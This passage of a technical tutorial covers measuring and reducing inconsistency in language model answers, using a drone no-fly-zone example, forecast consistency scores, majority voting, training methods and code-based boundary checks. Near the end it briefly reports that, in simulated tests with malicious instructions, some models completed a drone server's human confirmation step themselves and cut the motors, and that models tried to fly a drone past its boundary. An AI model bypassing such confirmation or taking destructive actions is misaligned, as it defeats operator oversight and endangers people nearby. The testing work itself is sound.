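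In the earlier no-fly-zone example, the threshold of 0.84 for the 500 km zone has a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.90, so its difference from 1.0 is larger than repeat variation would explain. But all those answers came from one wording, so the interval doesn't show whether the threshold would be the same with another wording. To find out, the tester would have to repeat the test with several wordings and resample the wordings.

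### How many families a test needs

A tester wants to know whether a model makes more errors when the distances are large. The tester asks 100 questions about small zones, then repeats them with every length multiplied by 100. Twelve answers change from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If scale had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then occur by chance 7.7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

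With twice as many families and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 0.7% of the time. The tester needs about 194 families to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

To estimate how often answers disagree, rather than compare two conditions, the number of families needed is

*N* = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *w*²,

where *f* is the expected share of families with disagreement and *w* is the margin of error. For a share of about 15% and a margin of 5 points, this comes to 196. Finding no disagreement at all is also less conclusive than it looks. If 84 independent checks all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

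If the number of answers is limited, adding families usually helps more than adding repeats. Suppose a tester can collect 800 answers and wants to measure the average difference between two wordings. Assume the true difference varies between families with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the model says yes about 80% of the time.

| Families | Repeats of each wording | Standard error of the average difference |
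|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 2 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 7.3 points |

Asking each question twice reduces precision only slightly and lets the tester measure how much the answers vary between repeats. Twenty repeats make sense when the tester needs to know which question families are affected.

### Consistency checks for forecasts

Consistency scores are well suited to forecasts because the correct answer may not be known for years. Fluri and colleagues tested four rules in 2023 and called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2. The table shows how often strong violations occurred at temperature zero.

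| Rule | Score | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of P(*A*) + P(not *A*) from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest minus smallest of four probabilities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | (1 − ρ)/2 over five years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the difference between P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) and P(*B* given *A*) × P(*A*) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires the two products in the last row to be equal, since both give the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. The rows are not comparable, because the square root makes a difference of just over 0.04 count as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while negation requires a gap of more than 0.2. This complicates Fluri and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 had improved on every rule except Bayes' rule, the most complex one.

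Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these scores with one based on betting. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a drone will enter a zone tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone could sell a bet on each outcome at those prices, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the drone does. Economists call such a riskless profit arbitrage. The team calculated it for a market in which the price changes as people trade, which for negation gives

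*V* = −2 log(√(*x*(1 − *y*)) + √((1 − *x*)*y*)),

where *x* and *y* are the probabilities of the event and of its negation, and log is the natural logarithm.

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, *V* is about 0.01, which the team used as the limit for a failed check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off from 1 by 0.1, *V* is about 0.057. The higher penalty makes sense because a 1% chance of staying out implies a 99% chance of entering, and raising a probability from 89% to 99% cuts the chance of the opposite outcome from 11% to 1%. Scores for all ten rules the team tested are in the same unit of profit, so they can be added together.

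OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the checks for negation and paraphrase. More consistent models tended to forecast better, but the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error varied by rule, from −0.36 to 0.92 across two sets of questions. Better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting, so a good consistency score can't replace checking the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

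### Later betting scores

Andrews and Sarkar extended the method to check all the rules that apply to a set of events at once. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a share's return would fall into each of two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 that it would fall into either. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. If these probabilities were the prices of bets that pay a dollar, someone who bought a third of each of the first two bets and sold a third of the last would make a certain profit of about 1.1 cents. The same figure, about 0.011, is the most that any of the three probabilities has to change to remove the contradiction when the correction is spread evenly across them. According to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), scores of this kind go back to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and 2003.

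Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy differed much less. With the same 100 cases, the team could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by consistency but only 32 by accuracy. A consistency test may therefore need fewer questions than an accuracy test to rank models, though it ranks them on a different property.

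These scores depend on which questions the tester asks and how. Adding events to a set can increase the profit but never reduce it, so only scores for the same set are comparable. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. An irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the contradictions worse. These results are reasons to ask each question in a new conversation, as in the no-fly-zone test, and without extra remarks.

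Researchers disagree about whether the size of a contradiction matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) counts only whether one exists, because a bettor can turn any certain profit into a larger one by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by limiting the total stake. Paleka and colleagues object that a model that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next would fail a strict test for no good reason. Their objection is persuasive for models that vary between runs. Reporting both the average size of the contradictions and the share of checks that fail by more than a stated tolerance would satisfy both sides.

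Large contradictions still occur. In the GPT-5.1 system that Yuan and colleagues tested, the mean squared error for negation was 0.047, the same as if every pair of probabilities added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%.

### Scoring free-form answers

Two paragraphs of advice from a model can use different words and still recommend the same thing. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models advise the US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but testers can still use the method.

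Shrivastava and colleagues compared answers using BERTScore, a program that represents each token as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. It matches the tokens in one text with the most similar ones in the other and gives a score of about 0 to 1. They defined inconsistency as 1 minus this score and averaged it over all 190 possible pairs among 20 answers.

To check the measure, they had GPT-4o mini answer general questions and then edit its answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the words and structure as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore took 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning. All five models exceeded that threshold in the crisis simulation, and the four OpenAI models did so even at a temperature of 0.2.

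The limit is probably too strict for this use. The test compared each text with an edited copy of itself, but the crisis answers were written separately and would differ in wording even if they gave the same advice. One pair from GPT-4 scored 0.73, twice the average score for a complete change of meaning. Both answers recommended talks through the United Nations and better protection for the same naval task force, although only one advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer. A fairer limit would come from separately written answers that people judge to recommend the same actions.

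The measure could also miss a serious contradiction. "The drone is inside the zone" and "The drone is not inside the zone" share almost all their words, so they may score as similar. If the answers contain clear decisions, the tester should extract and compare those directly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also compared, for the four OpenAI models only, how much answers varied when the prompt was reworded and when the same prompt was repeated. They wrote 20 equivalent versions of the prompt and ran each at temperature zero. For three of the models, these answers varied about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and for all four they varied less than repeated answers at 1.0. At ordinary temperatures, these results don't support the abstract's claim that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling. Answers differed more when the team changed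 the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, but those changes can justify different advice.

More recent work often has a language model judge the answers instead. Comparing verdicts, as Faghih and colleagues did, works when a question has a known answer. For advice, a tester could list the possible actions, such as withdrawing the ship or requesting talks, and have people record which of them each answer recommends. The tester could then calculate pairwise agreement for each action to see where the advice changed.

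## Reducing inconsistency and checking that the remedy worked

Once a tester knows which question families the model answers inconsistently, the easiest remedy to try is a clearer prompt. Asking each question in several ways takes more work, and training the model or moving the calculation into ordinary code takes even more.

### Defining the terms in the prompt

If a question asks whether a drone is "near" a zone, the model has to choose a threshold. The prompt can supply one, along with the unit and the point to measure from:

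> A circular no-fly zone has a radius of 5,000 m. All distances are ground distances from the centre. A drone is "inside" at less than 5,000 m, "near" from 5,000 m to 6,000 m, and "clear" beyond 6,000 m. A drone is 5,400 m from the centre. Is it inside, near or clear?

The answer is "near". Every length is in metres, so the model doesn't have to convert units. Definitions like these remove disagreements caused by ambiguity, but the model may still fail to apply them. The small models that Radouane and colleagues tested barely improved when the prompt stated the threshold.

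If the model can call other software, the descriptions of the available functions need the same care. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a program that lets language models fly drones. One function orders the drone to hold its position and returns immediately, but the function's description suggested a pause. Models that treated the function as a wait reported holding for about 10 seconds when the drone had held for only 2.6 to 5.1 seconds.

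### Converting questions to a standard form

A system can also convert every question to a standard form before the model answers it. For the no-fly zone, it could extract the distance and the radius, divide one by the other, and note whether the question asks about "inside" or "outside".

| Question | Distance | Radius | Ratio | Reverse the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a drone 4 km from the centre inside a zone with a 5 km radius? | 4,000 m | 5,000 m | 0.8 | No |
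| A zone is 10 km across. Is a drone 4,000 m from its centre outside it? | 4,000 m | 5,000 m | 0.8 | Yes |
| Is a drone 400 km from the centre inside a zone with a 500 km radius? | 400,000 m | 500,000 m | 0.8 | No |

All three questions become "Is 0.8 less than 1?", so only repeat variation can make the answers differ. The remaining risk is an error in the conversion. If the system mistakes "10 km across" for a 10 km radius, it will classify a drone 7 km from the centre as inside the zone, and repeating the standard question will not reveal the mistake.

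Models can do the rewriting. Choi describes an earlier method, Rephrase and Respond, in which one model rewords the question and another answers it, and reports that it improved reliability on a range of tasks. But rewording can make a question harder. *RePro* (2026) compared models' performance on mathematics problems and on rewritten versions that had passed checks of their validity and answers. Many models did worse on the rewritten versions, and Qwen2-1.5B scored 21.1 percentage points lower on the easiest problems. Some models improved, often because the new version clarified the conditions or standardised the notation. This supports standardising notation, but *RePro* did not test the remedy directly because it did not convert all versions of a question to a single form.

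### Taking a majority vote

Another option is to ask several variants of a question and take the most common answer, after reversing the answers to any negated variants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification, which is that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows, provided each answer is more likely right than wrong and the errors are independent. In one example, taking the majority of 40 sampled answers to each problem raised the accuracy of the 2022 model PaLM-540B on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

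Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of five variants correctly, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least three answers are correct is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%.

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. It raises the error rate when most variants lead to the same error. In the earlier invented results for the 500 km zone, the model's answers switched from yes to no too early, at 0.84 of the radius. The table shows the effect of taking a majority vote across five wordings that each produce the same shares of yes answers as in those results.

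| Distance ÷ radius | Correct answer | Single answer correct | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | yes | 80% | 94.2% |
| 0.9 | yes | 40% | 31.7% |
| 0.95 | yes | 25% | 10.4% |
| 1.05 | no | 90% | 99.1% |
| 1.1 | no | 90% | 99.1% |

Voting makes the model look much more consistent but hardly improves its accuracy. The chance that two answers to the same question agree rises from 79.6% for single answers to 90.4% for majority votes. Average accuracy, including the ratios 1.3 and 1.5, where the model was always right, rises only from 77.5% to 79.3%. Voting doesn't move the revealed threshold, because a majority is more likely to be yes than no only where a single answer is too.

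The mix of variants also affects the majority vote. If a model answers yes to everything near the boundary, three questions about "inside" and two about "outside" will produce a majority for "inside", whatever the truth. With equal numbers of each, the vote is tied, and the system can pass the question to a person.

Voting tolerates more wrong answers when a question has many possible answers. The *Guide* says it can work even if only 30% of answers are correct, provided the wrong answers are spread over many different values. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the errors can't be spread out. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, found that voting often misses a correct answer among the samples, and did better by training a small program to rank the candidates. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt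 small models on most of the hard science problems it examined.

### RoParQ: training a model to check a paraphrase

Training aims to change the model's answers themselves, so that the system doesn't have to query the model several times. For RoParQ, Choi took general-knowledge and mathematics questions from four existing multiple-choice sets and used each in its original wording and two rewordings, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B got some wordings, but not all, right in every one of the eight option orders he tried.

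This left 3,134 general-knowledge and 7,140 mathematics questions, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for the final test. The training examples instructed the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was correct for both. Choi used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

To measure consistency, Choi calculated a model's accuracy on each of the three versions of a question and took the standard deviation of the three figures. The XParaCon score averages these deviations over all questions:

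XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

A score of 2 means an average deviation of 25 percentage points, and each additional point halves the deviation. The table shows the three models Choi trained and larger models from the same families.

| Model | General accuracy | General XParaCon | Maths accuracy | Maths XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 2.186 | 73.8% | 1.924 |
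| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 79.8% | 2.629 | 68.5% | 2.316 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 3.219 | 86.3% | 3.114 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 3.272 | 93.4% | 3.762 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 2.663 | 34.4% | 2.728 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 73.5% | 2.854 | 40.5% | 2.617 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 85.5% | 3.121 | 89.9% | 3.435 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 2.848 | 94.2% | 4.489 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 82.1% | 2.920 | 95.1% | 4.856 |
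| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% | 3.136 | 93.5% | 4.034 |

XParaCon rose in five of the six comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, the average deviation fell from 22.0 to 16.2 points, about halfway to the 70B model's 10.7. Choi concludes that training can make small models as consistent as much larger ones. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B on mathematics, but that model was already more consistent than Qwen3-30B before training.

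The score can also be misleading. On mathematics, the untrained Mistral-7B got about two thirds of the questions wrong but still had a higher XParaCon than Llama-3.1-8B. A model that gets every version of a question wrong has a deviation of zero on that question, even if it chooses a different wrong option each time. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's XParaCon on mathematics while its accuracy fell by more than 5 points.

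There are two other reasons to doubt that training caused all of the improvement. First, the trained models were tested with a prompt that told them to write a paraphrase before answering, while the untrained models received an ordinary prompt, and this difference alone may have helped. Second, Choi selected the test questions because Llama-3.1-8B answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to that model could have made it look more consistent on them. Its score on general knowledge rose by 0.443, compared with 0.191 for Mistral-7B and 0.072 for Qwen3-4B, neither of which was used to select the questions. Testing every model with both prompts on unselected questions would separate these effects from the effect of training.

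### Training on agreement

A model can also learn from its own majority answers, without an answer key. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, asked each question in 4 to 15 wordings and trained the model to give the majority answer to all of them. They skipped questions without a clear majority. The training also moved the model's probabilities for wordings where it was uncertain or gave a different answer towards those for wordings where it confidently gave the majority answer.

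For Qwen2.5-3B, average agreement between pairs of wordings rose from 66.9% to 78.5% across 11 sets of questions. The average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, rose by 8.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement just as much, so the second part of the training may not be worth the extra complexity.

This method can also reinforce shared errors. One question set asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Before training, the model's answers agreed 85.0% of the time, but its F1 score was only 11.5. After training, agreement rose to 87.0% and F1 fell to 10.0. Hejabi and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

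Researchers disagree about how well such training carries over to new questions. Hejabi and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on another in 80 combinations, and agreement rose in 64 of them. They also found improvements on wordings left out of training. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, had less success with penalising a model during training when its output probabilities differ between wordings. On new tasks and wordings, this penalty gave the best results for Llama-3.1-8B, but for two Qwen3 models it did worse than training on a single wording. Sadrieh attributes the worse Qwen3 results to a failure to carry over, since the penalty did relatively better on familiar tasks and wordings.

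The two studies may not conflict. Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities of listed answers, while Sadrieh had the models write their answers. When Sadrieh also tried listed answers, the gaps between the best and worst wordings shrank, which suggests that listing the answers makes the test easier.

Simply mixing several wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy for three of Sadrieh's four models, but did not reliably reduce variation on individual questions. One reason may be that different wordings can push the same weight in opposite directions during training, as at least two wordings did for 57% of the weights. Dropping the adjustments that went against the majority nearly halved the variation in two small models, but had no such advantage in two 8B models trained with LoRA. Of six difficult questions that Sadrieh examined by hand, one model trained this way answered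 four consistently across all wordings, but one of those four answers was wrong.

*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025) found that training models on several prompts made their labelling of table columns more stable. All of these studies trained models on changes of wording or format. Getting a model to treat 4 km and 400 km alike would probably require training it on unit conversions and rescaled distances, then testing it on units and distances left out of the training.

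### Leaving exact geometry to code

Ordinary code can convert the distance and the radius to metres and check whether the distance is smaller. Given the right inputs, it returns the same answer at every scale. Two drone systems from 2026 use code to check a language model's commands.

In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), the model turns an instruction into a complete list of commands, such as "take off to 5 m" and "move forward 3 m". Separate software checks every movement against a permitted range of altitudes and a horizontal boundary around the takeoff point. If a movement would cross the boundary, the software cancels it and reports the failure, and the model can then replan a limited number of times.

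If an altitude is out of range, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value. This keeps the drone within its limits but can hide a mistake. If the user asked for 5 m and the model wrote 500 m, the drone would climb to the maximum altitude. Rejecting the command would expose the mistake. Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in simulation to find recurring faults, not to measure success rates, so *PEACE* shows how such a check can work but not how well the whole system performs.

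DroneServer checks both individual commands and whole missions against a boundary before sending them to the drone, so a single waypoint outside the boundary stops the mission before takeoff. Ramos Silva and Burke keep this boundary separate from the drone's own, which may be missing or switched off. In 110 simulated trials, they told models to fly a drone 50 km north, far beyond the boundary. The models declined in 48 trials and tried to send the drone there in 62. The server blocked all 62 attempts, so the drone stayed within the boundary even though the models' responses differed.

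A target 50 km away is easy to reject. In a real flight inside a netted cage, the server also rejected a target 30 m beyond the boundary. These tests show that the code enforces a limit when it receives the right coordinates, but they don't show that the coordinates will always be right.

### Errors that remain after adding code

Ramos Silva and Burke report that five times during their work, mixed altitude references turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. "Home" is the drone's takeoff point, which the table assumes is 150 m above sea level.

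| How the receiving software measures altitude | Correct number | Result of sending 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Upwards from home | 20 | 20 m above home |
| Upwards from sea level | 170 | 130 m below home |
| Downwards from home | −20 | 20 m below home |

The five errors were in the researchers' own code, not in a model's output. In one case the reference point had moved, because the autopilot resets zero altitude to the drone's current height whenever someone arms it (enables its motors). The server now has separate position commands for different references, because guessing the wrong reference is a safety error.

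They also found a unit mismatch. A software library's documentation gave battery charge as a fraction from 0 to 1, but with one autopilot the library returned 77 for a battery at 77%. The server would have ordered the drone home at 0.25 or below, which a reading in percent would almost never reach. Ramos Silva and Burke corrected this by converting the reading before using it.

The model can make similar mistakes when it passes values to the code. Suppose a zone has a radius of 1 km and an operator reports that a drone is 2,000 feet from the zone's centre. That is about 610 m, so the drone is inside. If the model passes the distance as 2,000 m, the code will place the drone outside, even though its calculation is correct for that input. A drone 400 m beyond the edge is 1,400 m from the centre, but the code will place it inside if the model passes 400 m as the distance from the centre.

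The code can prevent some of these errors by rejecting any request that lacks a number, a unit or a reference point. It can also show the operator the values it received. The operator, not the model, should confirm them, because in simulated tests of DroneServer with malicious instructions, some models completed the server's confirmation step themselves and cut the drone's motors.

A tester can separately check the values the model passes to the code. If an operator describes the same situation in metres, kilometres and feet, these values should be equivalent, allowing for rounding. Comparing them can reveal an error even when the final answers happen to agree.

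### Testing the remedy

The final test should cover the complete system, including its prompt, any voting and any code, because people will use all of it together. The tester writes new question families that nobody used to develop the remedy, since putting new numbers in an old template is not enough. Some families should have unfamiliar wording, units and scales, and the correct answers should include both yes and no. To produce new wordings, the tester could follow *Hallucination-R1*, in which several models each reword a question eight times and the team keeps only the versions that preserve its meaning.

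The tester should decide what counts as a pass before running the test, because later changes can raise doubts about the results. Ramos Silva and Burke made four changes to their scoring rules or test conditions after some flights had taken place, and all four made passing easier. One corrected a real mismatch, since the server reported arrival when a model was within 20 m of a target but the scoring required 15 m. Using 20 m for both reduced the number of failures only slightly, from 126 to 123 out of 1,037 trials.

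The table gives invented results for three remedies, each tested on the same 200 families of five yes-or-no questions. Every question has an answer, so a refusal counts as an error, but refusing all five questions in a family counts as agreement.

| System | Answers correct | Families with all five agreeing | Families with all five correct | Questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 85% | 62% | 58% | 1% |
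| Remedy A | 92% | 84% | 80% | 1% |
| Remedy B | 80% | 94% | 77% | 1% |
| Remedy C | 71% | 93% | 69% | 24% |

Only remedy A passes. Remedy B has the highest agreement, but it gives five matching wrong answers in 17% of families, up from 4% before. Remedy C leaves almost a quarter of the questions unanswered. Both B and C increase the share of families with all five answers correct, so even that score can't replace accuracy. The tester should also include some questions that can't be answered, to check that the system doesn't guess.

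If someone adjusts the prompt or retrains the model after seeing the failures, those families are no longer new, and the next test needs fresh ones. The tester should also repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the code changes, and record the exact versions each time. Companies can revise or withdraw a model, as happened during Ramos Silva and Burke's project. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore recommend that any test meant to be reused include at least one model running on the tester's own computer. That model stays the same, so if its score changes by more than repeat variation would explain, something in the test itself has changed.
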